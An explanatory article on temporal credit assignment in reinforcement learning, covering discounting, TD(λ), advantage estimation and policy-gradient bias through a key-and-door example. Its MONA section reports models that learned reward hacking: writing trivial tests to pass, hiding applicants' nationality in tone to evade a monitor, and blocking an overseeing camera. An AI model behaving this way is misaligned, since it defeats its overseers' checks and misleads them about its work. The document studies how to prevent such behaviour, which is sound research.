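# Temporal credit assignment with delayed rewards: discounting by closeness in time, equal credit for every move, and where each fails

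## The problem of delayed reward

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which of an agent's earlier actions caused a reward that arrives later. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives numerical rewards or penalties, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In chess, for example, the result comes only after the last move, but the mistake that lost the game may have been made thirty moves earlier. Two crude rules are often used in practice. One gives more credit to actions closer in time to the reward, and the other gives every action in the game equal credit for the final result.

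*Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) gives the classic statement of the problem. Minsky wrote that a game has one clear criterion of success, but each win or loss involves "a vast number of internal decisions". One solution he considered is to divide the credit equally, so that if a million decisions go into a win, each gets a millionth of the credit. He thought this could work where the parts that receive the credit are nearly independent of one another, but that systems built this way would be weak problem-solvers. As a cautionary example, he described Friedberg's program, which generated random 64-instruction programs for a simulated computer, ran each one, and reinforced its individual instructions whenever the whole program succeeded. It solved some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed the scheme for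 crediting single instructions when the credit belonged to groups of instructions working together.

The number of decisions per result has since become very large in some fields. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of language-model training, gives the length of a single reasoned answer as 500 to over 30,000 tokens (word fragments), and each token counts as an action. When the model also uses tools, tasks routinely run to 100,000 tokens or more, often with one pass-or-fail result at the end.

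### Terms and notation

- A state is the situation the agent faces at step t, and an action is what it does there: sₜ and aₜ.
- A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour, which gives each action a probability in each state: π(a | s).
- An episode is a stretch of experience, such as one game, whose rewards depend (by assumption) only on actions inside it: s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, and so on to the end.
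- The return is the sum of rewards from a given step on: Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … Many methods first shrink late rewards by a discount factor; here every reward counts in full.
- The value of a state is the return to expect from it if the agent goes on acting as it does now: V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s], where E stands for the average over many episodes.
- The advantage of an action is the expected return after that action minus the value of the state: A(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a] − V(s).
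- A baseline is a reference level that a learning rule subtracts from the return, so that it judges actions against what the agent expected: Gₜ − b(sₜ). The usual choice for b is the value V.

An action's credit is how much it changed the outcome compared with what the agent would otherwise have done in that situation, and the advantage measures this difference. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) arrives at the advantage from statistics, where the causal effect of a treatment is the difference between its outcome and the outcome another treatment would have produced. An agent usually has more than two actions, so there is no single alternative to compare against. The paper instead compares each action with the average outcome under the agent's own policy.

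### The key and the door

*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced a task called Key-to-Door. The agent has to pick up a key, then spends a while collecting apples for points, and later reaches a door that only the key opens. In a simplified version of the task, everything can be calculated exactly.

An episode has ten steps, with two choices at each. At step 1, the agent takes a key or leaves it. The choices at steps 2 to 9 have no effect. At step 10, the agent tries the door or walks away. The reward is 1 if it has the key and tries the door, and 0 otherwise. The agent can always tell whether it has the key, and it starts by making each choice with probability 1/2.

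We can calculate each action's advantage by working backwards from step 10. If the agent has the key at that step, trying the door gives a reward of 1 and walking away gives 0, so the state's value is 0.5 and the advantage of trying the door is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. With the key, the value stays at 0.5 during steps 2 to 9 whatever the agent does, so each of those actions has an advantage of 0. Every state without the key has a value of 0, so taking the key at step 1 leads to a value of 0.5 and leaving it leads to 0. The starting value is the average of these, 0.25, and the advantage of taking the key is 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25.

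| Episode | Chance | Reward | Step 1 | Steps 2–9 | Step 10 | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes key, tries door | 1/4 | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Takes key, walks away | 1/4 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Leaves key | 1/2 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

In the successful episode, the advantages add up to the reward minus the starting value, 1 − 0.25. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) proves that this holds for any episode in a deterministic environment. In such an environment, an action's advantage is its immediate reward plus the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. Over an episode, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only the rewards and the starting value remain. The sum also holds for failed episodes. Taking the key was a good move even in the episodes where the agent then walked away from the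 door.

All these numbers are relative to how the agent behaves now. Once it takes the key every time (and still tries the door half the time), the starting value rises to 0.5 and the advantage of taking the key falls to 0, even though the door still can't be opened without it. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) allows other points of comparison, such as a fixed older policy or purely random behaviour. It also divides the credit differently, using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each action adds over every order in which the actions could be added. For the successful episode above, with the random agent as the reference, this gives the key and the door 0.375 each, because neither is any use without the other. The advantage gives the door twice as much as the key because the agent already has the key by step 10. Both divisions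 add up to 0.75. Most training methods try to estimate the advantage.

### Correlation and luck

After a single successful episode, each of the ten actions has been followed by success every time it was taken. More episodes will remove the accidental correlations, but some correlations are systematic. Suppose the agent develops a habit at step 5 of turning left nine times in ten when it holds the key and one time in ten when it does not. Episodes with a left turn now succeed 45% of the time and episodes with a right turn 5% of the time, even though the turn still has no effect on the outcome. The turn's advantage is correctly 0, because the advantage compares left with right in the same state, with the key or without it.

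This only works if the state contains whatever influenced the choice of action. Pan and colleagues say they can do without more complex causal methods because they assume the agent sees everything relevant. Zhang proves that without this assumption, even unlimited records may not reveal the sign of the credit. Suppose the agent takes action 1 when a hidden fair coin lands on 1 and action 0 when it lands on 0, and every recorded episode ends in a reward of 1. In one possible case, action 1 always earns the reward, while action 0 earns it only when the coin lands on 0. In another, action 0 always earns the reward, while action 1 earns it only when the coin lands on 1. The records are identical in both cases, but action 1 is better by half a point on average in the first and worse by half a point in the second.

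Credit for an action also needs to be separated from luck. In Pan and Schölkopf's example, two people each buy a lottery ticket and only one wins, though their choices were equally good. For random environments, they add a luck term at each step, equal to the value of the state that occurred minus the average value of the states that could have occurred. If the lock jams half the time, a successful episode's total of 1 consists of a starting value of 0.125, plus 0.125 for taking the key, 0.25 for trying the door and 0.5 for the lock not jamming. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this breakdown to agents that see only part of their surroundings, using the agent's history in place of the state.

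### Bias and variance

A real agent has to estimate these numbers from its episodes. An estimate is biased if it is wrong on average, and it has high variance if it changes a lot from one episode to the next.

The most direct estimate of the key's credit is the return of an episode in which the agent took the key, minus the starting value. This gives +0.75 half the time and −0.25 the other half. The average is the true credit, +0.25, so the estimate is unbiased, but no single episode gives the right value, and the standard deviation is 0.5, twice the credit. Averaging about 100 such episodes reduces the typical error to 0.05. For an irrelevant choice at step 5, made while holding the key, the same method gives +0.5 or −0.5, and the average approaches the true credit of 0 just as slowly.

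Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe crediting a reward to whatever came before it as *post hoc ergo propter hoc* reasoning. In their example, a girl named Alice plays soccer poorly with strangers but wins because her teammate is excellent. The standard estimate makes everything she did that day more likely. A baseline that does not depend on the action usually reduces the variance and adds no bias, but it does not solve the problem here because Alice could not have known beforehand how good her teammate was.

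Unrelated rewards along the way make the key's credit much harder to estimate. If each of steps 2 to 9 pays 0 or 5 points on a coin flip, the key's true credit is still +0.25, but the variance of the estimate rises from 0.25 to 50.25, even with the average payout subtracted. The number of episodes needed rises from 100 to about 20,000. Hung and colleagues showed that, in general, when the variance of these distracting rewards is large, the signal-to-noise ratio of the learning update is inversely proportional to it. In their Key-to-Door runs, agents with a standard memory network learned to fetch the key only when the apple rewards varied little.

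An agent can reduce this variance, but introduce bias, by bootstrapping, which means using its current estimate of the value of holding the key instead of waiting for the episode to end. Early in training, that estimate and the estimate for the starting state may both still be 0. The key then gets a credit of 0 in every episode, which has no variance but is wrong, and the credit becomes more accurate only as the value estimates improve. Even so, Pan and colleagues report that bootstrapping methods tend to learn faster in practice than methods that wait for the full return.

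### Depth, density and breadth

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the difficulty of assigning credit to three properties of a task.

Depth is the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome. Stretching the key-and-door task from ten steps to a thousand leaves the true credits at +0.25 for the key and +0.5 for the door, but adds many actions in between that don't affect the outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish outcomes that need further correct actions from outcomes that merely arrive late and that no later action can influence much. The key is an example of the first kind, because it helps only if someone then tries the door.

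Density is how often actions affect the return. The literature often conflates sparse rewards with delayed rewards, which the survey rightly criticizes. Actions may affect rewards often but only after a delay, or immediately but very rarely. Density is low when the environment is so random that actions barely influence it, or when only a few states or action sequences lead to the goal. The survey measures density by how much knowing the action changes the predicted distribution of returns, on average, under the policy that maximizes this change. If even this maximum is small, experience contains little information for assigning credit.

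Breadth is the number of different routes to the same result. If a spare key is within reach at step 9, and the agent takes it half the time when it needs one, the task becomes easier and the starting value rises to 0.375. But the credit for taking the first key drops from 0.25 to 0.125, because the agent can still succeed without it. Pignatelli and colleagues add that common algorithms stop exploring once they have found a few good routes, which leaves them with poor estimates for the rest. Those poor estimates make the advantage inaccurate, because it compares an action with its alternatives.

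### Credit assignment and exploration

An agent's score may stay flat because it assigns credit badly or because it has never succeeded. Credit assignment can begin only after exploration has produced a first success. In the key-and-door task, a random agent succeeds in one episode out of four, so exploration is not an obstacle and slow learning must come from poor credit assignment. If reaching the key instead took one particular sequence of twenty left-or-right turns, the agent would succeed about once in two million episodes, and even the best credit rule would have almost no successes to learn from.

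Pignatelli and colleagues propose a test along these lines: if an agent has already experienced enough successes and still fails to improve, the fault lies in credit assignment. It isn't known how many successes are enough, so they suggest ranking methods by how few they need. Common algorithms seem to need many. The survey cites several that struggle to learn from a handful of isolated successes, including PPO, a widely used method for training policies. It also reports large improvements when the agent replays its successful experiences more often.

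## Credit by closeness in time

Proximity discounting gives an action less credit the more time passes between it and the reward. Most reinforcement learning systems do this with two numbers, each between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ (gamma) makes late rewards worth less, which changes the agent's goal. The trace parameter λ (lambda) changes only how the agent estimates its progress towards that goal. The two are easy to confuse because formulas usually multiply them, as γλ.

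### The discount factor

With discounting, the return becomes Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, so a reward that arrives k steps later counts for γᵏ of its full amount. In the key-and-door task with γ = 0.9, the reward comes in the same step as the decision to try the door, so that decision is credited with the full reward. Picking up the key happens nine steps earlier, so it is credited with 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, of the reward.

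Discounting multiplies each action's original credit by these shares. The credit for the door stays at +0.5, while the credit for the key drops from +0.25 to about +0.097, so the door now gets about five times the key's credit instead of twice. The choices at steps 2 to 9 still get 0, because the value of holding the key grows by about 11% with each step towards the door whatever the agent does.

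Discounting can also change which action is best. Suppose that leaving the key earned 0.4 points immediately, and that the agent always tries the door when it has the key. Taking the key earns 1 point in the end, so it is the better choice. At γ = 0.9, however, that point is worth only 0.39 at step 1, so a perfectly trained agent will leave the key. More training won't help, because leaving the key is the best choice under the discounted goal.

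| γ | Half-life of a reward | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Share left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 steps | 10 steps | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 100 steps | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 1,000 steps | 90% |

The effective horizon is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, and roughly measures how far ahead the agent considers rewards. A reward at exactly that distance still keeps over a third of its weight, so the horizon is not a cut-off.

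Values of γ that look similar can lead to very different behaviour. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 extends the effective horizon from 20 steps to 100. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared an agent that plans only for reward with one that also values information, on tasks where the agent must make several observations before it acts. Valuing information gave no advantage at γ = 0.9 or 0.95, but at 0.99 it raised the success rate by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on another.

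### TD(λ), step by step

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, described a family of methods that learn from the difference between successive predictions, without waiting for the final outcome. The best known is TD(λ), which learns the value of each state. It keeps a second number for each state, the eligibility trace e(s), which records how recently and how often the agent has been there. At each step, the agent does four things:

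1. It computes the prediction error, δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). This is positive if things went better than expected.
2. It multiplies every state's trace by γλ, so old visits fade.
3. It adds 1 to the trace of the state it has just acted in.
4. It updates every state's value in proportion to its trace: V(s) ← V(s) + α δₜ e(s), where α is a small step size.

Suppose the agent succeeds at the key-and-door task for the first time, with γ = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. Each step counts as a separate state, and all values start at 0. The values don't change during the first nine steps, because the agent predicts no reward and gets none. At step 10, the reward produces a prediction error of 1. The state at the door has a trace of 1, the state before it has 0.81, and so on back to the starting state, which has 0.81⁹, or about 0.15. The value of standing at the door with the key rises to 0.1, and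 the value of the starting state rises to about 0.015.

With λ = 0, only the value of the state at the door would change in this episode. The next episode could change the value of the state before it, and the starting state's value could not change until the tenth. With λ = 1, the starting state's trace would be 0.39, and all the decay would come from γ. The agent is trying to learn the same values in all three cases.

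Once the values are accurate, the agent gets a learning signal as soon as it takes the key, before it reaches the door. Holding the key at step 2 has a value of 0.215, and the starting value is 0.097. Taking the key therefore produces a prediction error of 0.9 × 0.215 − 0.097 = +0.097, which equals its discounted advantage.

### Generalized advantage estimation

Policy-gradient methods make each action more or less likely in proportion to its credit, so they need an advantage estimate for every action taken. Many use the formula that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed:

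Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The prediction errors and the decay are the same as in TD(λ), but the sum runs forward from the action. The formula above is a weighted average of simpler estimates. The k-step estimate adds the actual rewards from the k steps after an action to the discounted value of the state reached, then subtracts the value of the starting state. As k grows, the estimate depends less on the value function and more on luck. The average gives each k-step estimate a weight of (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹. At λ = 0, only the first prediction error remains, and at λ = 1, the result is the discounted return minus the value of the starting state.

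The table shows the credit for taking the key at γ = 0.9. The first number in each cell is the credit when the agent tries the door, and the second is the credit when it walks away.

| λ | All values still 0 | Accurate values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | +0.097 / +0.097 |
| 0.9 | +0.15 / 0 | +0.17 / +0.02 |
| 1 | +0.39 / 0 | +0.29 / −0.10 |

With accurate values, every row averages +0.097, and lowering λ only reduces noise. With untrained values, the estimate for leaving the key is 0, so each row should average 0.194, the true discounted gap between taking the key and leaving it. Only λ = 1 gives that average, while λ = 0.9 gives 0.075 and λ = 0 gives 0.

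Schulman and colleagues treat the undiscounted total reward as the real goal and γ purely as a way to reduce variance. By that standard, a γ below 1 causes bias however good the value function is, while a λ below 1 causes bias only when the value function is wrong. This probably explains why the best λ in their experiments was lower than the best γ. A simulated two-legged robot learned to walk best with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. Each time step lasted a hundredth of a second, so the effective horizon was one to two seconds, in episodes of up to twenty. That can be enough for walking if most of a movement's effect on balance and speed shows up quickly.

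### From Klopf's neurons to the recency heuristic

The eligibility trace started as a theory about neurons. Klopf (1972), in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, proposed that each neuron acts to get as much excitation and as little inhibition as possible. After a neuron fires, a few hundred milliseconds or more pass. If further excitation arrives within about a second, the neuron strengthens the synapses that made it fire. Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, describe Klopf's credit curve as an inverted U, in which eligibility starts low, peaks after a delay and then falls. Such a curve would suit an environment where effects always take about the same time to arrive.

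In the late 1970s, a group at the University of Massachusetts examined whether Klopf's ideas were new and worth pursuing. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, recalls joining as a postdoctoral researcher, with Richard Sutton joining later as a graduate student. The group concluded that researchers had mostly neglected trial-and-error learning, often because they confused it with learning from labelled examples. Its later work replaced the inverted U with a simpler curve that jumps to its peak and then decays. Sutton (1984), in *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, called for credit that falls steadily towards zero with time, a rule known as the recency heuristic.

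Assigning credit by closeness in time works partly because many causes act quickly and because late rewards are noisier evidence about early actions. The method is also simple and needs little memory, since the agent stores one extra number per state and no record of the episode. *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (Zheng, Vuorio and colleagues, 2022) attributes its popularity to this simplicity and to proofs that it reaches the correct values under certain conditions, but notes that nobody has shown it to be the best way to assign credit.

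### What happens when credit rises with delay

If an agent knew that effects took five steps to arrive, it would seem sensible to give the most credit to actions from five steps ago. Daley and colleagues showed that this can go badly wrong in TD learning. They considered every rule that updates a state's value by a weighted sum of later prediction errors,

h₀δₜ + h₁γδₜ₊₁ + h₂γ²δₜ₊₂ + …,

and defined two versions of the recency heuristic:

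- **Weak:** the weights never increase and never become negative (hᵢ ≥ hᵢ₊₁ ≥ 0).
- **Strong:** the weights always decrease but stay above zero (hᵢ > hᵢ₊₁ > 0).

TD(λ) has hᵢ = λⁱ, so it satisfies the strong version whenever λ is strictly between 0 and 1. An n-step return uses n actual rewards and then the value function. It gives the first n errors a weight of 1 and the rest 0, so it satisfies only the weak version. Klopf's inverted U satisfies neither.

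Their main result is that a rule satisfying the weak version always converges to the correct values, under the usual conditions on step sizes. The proof rewrites the rule as a combination of n-step returns, weighting the n-step return by hₙ₋₁ − hₙ. If the h's never increase, none of these weights is negative, and the rule, scaled so that h₀ = 1, is an ordinary average. Leaving chance aside, a full update towards an n-step return shrinks the largest error in the values to at most γⁿ of its size, so an average of such updates must shrink it too. If the h's increase anywhere, at least one weight is negative, so the others add up to more than 1. The errors then shrink more slowly or grow, though a rule that violates the condition only slightly can still converge.

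The counterexample has two states, A and B, and no rewards, so both true values are 0. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.4 and switches with probability 0.6. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The learning rule is TD(0) with a delay of one step, so it updates each state's value using the prediction error from one step later.

Suppose the agent's estimates are +1 for A and −1 for B. The average prediction error in A is 0.9 × (0.4 − 0.6) − 1 = −1.18, and in B it is +1.18. Without the delay, these errors would bring both estimates much closer to 0. With the delay, the agent updates A using the error from the next state, which is B six times out of ten. A's average correction is therefore 0.9 × (0.6 × 1.18 − 0.4 × 1.18) = +0.21, which is in the wrong direction. After one full update the estimates are about +1.21 and −1.21, and after ten they are nearly +7 and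 −7. The estimates diverge in the same way from any starting point where they differ.

This is a bad result for such a simple problem, which has no random sampling error and a separate entry in memory for each state. But it applies only to learning values by bootstrapping. An agent that waited for the end of each episode and averaged the actual returns would get 0 for both states immediately. The result doesn't rule out other methods of finding the responsible action, and the paper suggests that delayed credit may need a different learning signal. The result also doesn't require credit to fade quickly, because equal weights on all later errors (λ = 1) satisfy the weak version too.

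Daley and colleagues also looked at whether weights that decrease all the way have any advantage. They proved an upper limit, which they call loose, on the variance of any rule that satisfies the weak version. The limit depends only on how much the prediction errors vary, on γ, and on how fast the rule is guaranteed to shrink errors, so two rules with the same guaranteed speed have the same limit even if one spreads credit much further back.

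They then tested several rules with matched guaranteed speeds on a random walk along 19 states, with a reward of −1 at one end and +1 at the other. Weights that fell in uneven stairs did slightly better than the smooth decay of TD(λ) when the step size was large. Weights that dropped to zero after 10 or 20 steps did worse. So the smoothness of the decay doesn't seem to matter much, and the benefit comes from the long tail.

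### Why a short horizon can help

A lower γ reduces the variance of the return. If every reward carries independent noise with variance σ², the discounted return over a long episode has a variance of σ²/(1 − γ²), which is about 50σ² at γ = 0.99 and about 5σ² at γ = 0.9. This helps with actions whose effects arrive within the horizon, but for something as distant as the key, the credit can shrink faster than the noise.

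A short horizon can also prevent overfitting. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that build a model of their environment from limited data and then plan as if the model were correct. They showed that planning with a discount factor, γ, smaller than the one that defines the real goal, γ_eval, can give better results on that goal, even when computing time is unlimited.

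To explain this, they counted the policies that could be optimal in some version of the environment with the same rewards. At γ = 0, there is only one (barring ties), which takes the highest immediate reward in each state. The agent then ignores what happens next, so errors in its predictions of the next state can't mislead it. Raising γ never removes a policy from this set and can add many. With 10 states and 2 actions, the set can grow to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner with more policies to choose from has more chances to pick one that looks good only because of random patterns in the data.

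Their bound on the loss has two parts. If R is the largest possible reward, N the number of policies on the list, n the number of samples for each state and action, and S and A the numbers of states and actions, then with probability at least 1 − p the loss is no more than

R(γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAN/p) / 2n].

The first part of the bound is the loss from planning for the wrong goal, and it is zero when γ = γ_eval. The second part is the loss from using an inaccurate model. It grows with γ and shrinks with more data, so the bound is often lowest at an intermediate γ.

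Experiments on 1,000 randomly generated environments, all with γ_eval = 0.99, were consistent with this. With 5 to 50 short runs of data, the best γ for planning was well below 0.99 on average, and it rose as the data increased. No fixed γ was best for every amount of data, but choosing γ by cross-validation (testing each candidate on data held back from the model) came close to the best result throughout. Similarly, when a search program was tested on a game-like task, the best search depth was always intermediate and increased as the program ran more simulations.

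The bound left open whether the list of policies grows gradually with γ or in sudden jumps, which would make γ hard to tune. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the list appears to grow gradually. In *POMRL* (2022), prior knowledge of the environment had the same effect as extra data and made a longer horizon worthwhile. A single γ may still fit a whole environment poorly, because a few states can be enough to require a very long horizon. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) raises the possibility of giving different states different discount factors.

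Long horizons also cause trouble outside planning with a learned model. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) trained TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, on a task with a fixed time limit. TD3 learned with γ up to 0.99 and failed above that, even though the task's goal was to maximize the undiscounted total reward.

### MONA: short horizons against reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers did not want. Some hacks take a single action, while others take several, at least two of which are each necessary but not enough on their own. The early steps of a multi-step hack may earn no reward themselves. Ordinary training still reinforces them because it credits them with some of the later reward, so better credit assignment makes these hacks easier to learn.

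Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed cutting off this flow. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains each action only on the reward for that step, which is the same as setting γ to 0. A step here can be a whole response from a language model. On its own, this would produce an agent that never learns to fetch the key. So an overseer adds a second reward, based on how useful the action seems for the future. The agent then learns to maximize

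immediate reward + approval.

An overseer who knew about the door would approve of taking the key. The overseer can be a person, another model or a hand-written rule, but the approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer can recognize why each step is useful. The paper proves that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to win the current approval, for example by misleading the overseer.

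The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, using the same rewards for both. The first two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had two steps per episode.

In the programming environment, the model wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests were rewarded for being correct, but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA gave easy tests no credit for the high score that followed. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

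In the loan environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the information in its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The model trained with MONA matched the best possible score without that information, and swapping the nationalities did not affect its performance.

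In one experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's reward by mistake, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information, which counts against the idea that the monitor taught the model to hide its reasoning. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, and the episode ended when the camera detected it. An agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. With perfect approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box as intended, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but a range of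 horizons still gave good performance without blocking the camera.

The problem returned when approval was based on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each episode, and the result served as the approval for the first step. The frozen model responded to the tone of the agent's summary, so the agent again learned to encode nationality in it.

By design, MONA gives up reward that ordinary training would find, including reward from good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty finding move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. Someone also has to supply useful approval for every step, and the steps have to be small enough to judge.

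Single-step hacks remain possible. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. The researchers advised improving monitoring before using MONA on the systems of early 2025, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They designed MONA mainly for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

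## Where closeness in time misleads

Crediting actions by their closeness to a reward can fail in three ways. Discounting can change the goal, so that even perfect learning produces the wrong behaviour. The learning signal can reach early actions too slowly or get lost in noise. Actions just before a reward can get credit for it even if they did not affect it.

### A different goal

Suppose an agent can take either the key or an apple beside it that gives an immediate 0.4 points. At γ = 0.9, as in the earlier example, the key is worth at most 0.39 points, so the agent will take the apple. Without discounting, the key is the better choice throughout training, because it is worth 0.5 points to an agent that tries the door half the time and 1 point to an agent that always tries it.

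With discounting, the agent's choice between the key and the apple depends on what it has already learned. An agent that always tries the door prefers the key when γ is above about 0.903, but one that tries the door only half the time needs a γ above about 0.975. So at γ = 0.95, an untrained agent prefers the apple, even though the key would be worth more once it had learned to use the door. Each time it takes the apple, it misses a chance to practise at the door, so it may never switch to the key.

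Raising γ only increases the delay needed to cause the problem. If the door comes 999 steps after the key, the key is worth 0.37 points even at γ = 0.999. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, note that every γ below 1 causes this kind of mistake if the delay is long enough.

### An update that follows neither goal

Policy-gradient training changes a policy in the direction that increases expected return fastest, which is the gradient. For the discounted return, the correct gradient contains two discounts. The first shrinks each reward according to how long it comes after the action. The second multiplies the whole update for an action by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began, because the discounted return discounts every reward from the start of the episode. At γ = 0.99, an action 500 steps into the episode would get less than 1% of the weight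 of the first action.

Programs usually leave out this second discount, which lets them keep learning from late actions. Nota and Thomas examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO. All eight left out the discount, and only one of the accompanying papers mentioned the omission.

Nota and Thomas proved that without the second discount, the update need not be the gradient of any function at all. Their counterexample works like a two-step version of the key and the door. The agent takes the key with probability p, and if it has the key, it opens the door with probability q. Each probability has its own adjustable parameter. The average updates to the two parameters are:

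- **Key:** γ × p(1 − p) × q
- **Door:** p × q(1 − q)

If these updates were the gradient of a single function, a small change in the door parameter would affect the key's update as much as the same change in the key parameter affects the door's update. The effect on the key's update is γp(1 − p)q(1 − q), and the effect on the door's is p(1 − p)q(1 − q). They are equal only when γ = 1. Restoring the second discount would multiply the door's update by γ and make the two effects equal.

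The agent still learns the right behaviour in this example, because both updates are always positive. In another of their examples, it learns the worst possible behaviour. There, γ is 0, and the agent has to choose action A with the same probability in every state:

- In the first state, A earns 1 point and B loses 1.
- In the second state, A loses 2 points but leads to a gain of 100. B earns 2 points but leads to a loss of 100.

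Always choosing A gives a total of 99 points, and always choosing B gives −99. A is also better under the discounted goal, which at γ = 0 counts only the first reward of the episode. But the common update gives both states equal weight and uses only the immediate reward in each. B's 4-point lead in the second state outweighs A's 2-point lead in the first, so the agent learns to choose B every time. The example uses one probability for every state, and similar constraints arise in practice because neural networks share parameters between states and agents that see only part of their surroundings often can't tell two states apart.

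The proof covers the plain form of the update, averaged over complete episodes. In an October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas stress that applying the proof to a particular algorithm requires accounting for that algorithm's other changes to the update. They also say that nobody knows exactly why methods without the second discount work so well in practice. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the common update as a biased approximation of the undiscounted gradient. This reading seems more natural, since the update and that gradient are identical at γ = 1 and most designers care about the total reward.

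### Slow learning and noisy learning

Even when the goal is right, a long delay makes learning hard. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved one result about temporal-difference learning, which bootstraps, and another about Monte Carlo learning, which waits for the complete return.

The temporal-difference result assumes that all estimates start at 0, that the only reward comes at the end, and that the step size α is fixed and below 1. If the agent bootstraps one step at a time, the first change to the estimate for an action i steps before the last is only αⁱ⁺¹ times the reward. So in the key-and-door task with α = 0.1, the key's estimate first changes in the tenth episode at the earliest, and by at most one ten-billionth of a point. Eligibility traces carry some of the reward back in the first episode, but the share still shrinks exponentially with distance from the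 reward.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the delay, but this doesn't hold for every task, because later updates can be much larger than the first. If every episode followed the same successful path, the key's estimate would get halfway to its correct value after about 97 episodes, and this number would grow roughly in proportion to the delay. Their argument is about agents that take many different routes and so get fewer chances to build on the same estimates.

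Monte Carlo learning avoids this bias but has high variance. If the final reward is partly random, it adds noise to the return from every earlier state that can lead to it. If each state can be reached from three others, with little overlap, the randomness affects three states one step earlier, nine two steps earlier and 243 five steps earlier. Assuming random connections between states, Arjona-Medina and colleagues showed that the total number of affected states grows exponentially with the delay at first, then linearly once the noise has spread to nearly every earlier state.

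This result concerns the number of noisy estimates, not how noisy each one is. In the key-and-door task, there are only two possible states at each step, with the key or without it, so the number of noisy estimates can grow only linearly. The exponential growth matters in larger environments. The researchers tested it on a 31-by-31 grid, where an agent had to defuse a bomb to earn a reward at the end of the episode. As the delay rose from 5 to 30 steps, the number of estimates with high variance grew exponentially. When the researchers trained agents to solve the task, some runs with long delays still hadn't succeeded at the limit of 100 million episodes.

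### Apples between the key and the door

The original Key-to-Door task has both a long delay and a lot of noise. The agent moves through simulated rooms, making 15 decisions a second. It has 5 seconds to find the key, then spends 30 seconds collecting apples before reaching the door. Opening the door leads to a 10-point reward. Each apple is worth 5 points and there are 36 on average, so collecting them all earns about 180 points, with a standard deviation of 25.

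With a discount factor of γ = 0.96, a 10-point reward 450 steps away is worth about a ten-millionth of a point. At γ = 0.998, it is worth about 4 points, but the agent also credits actions in the key room for many of the apples.

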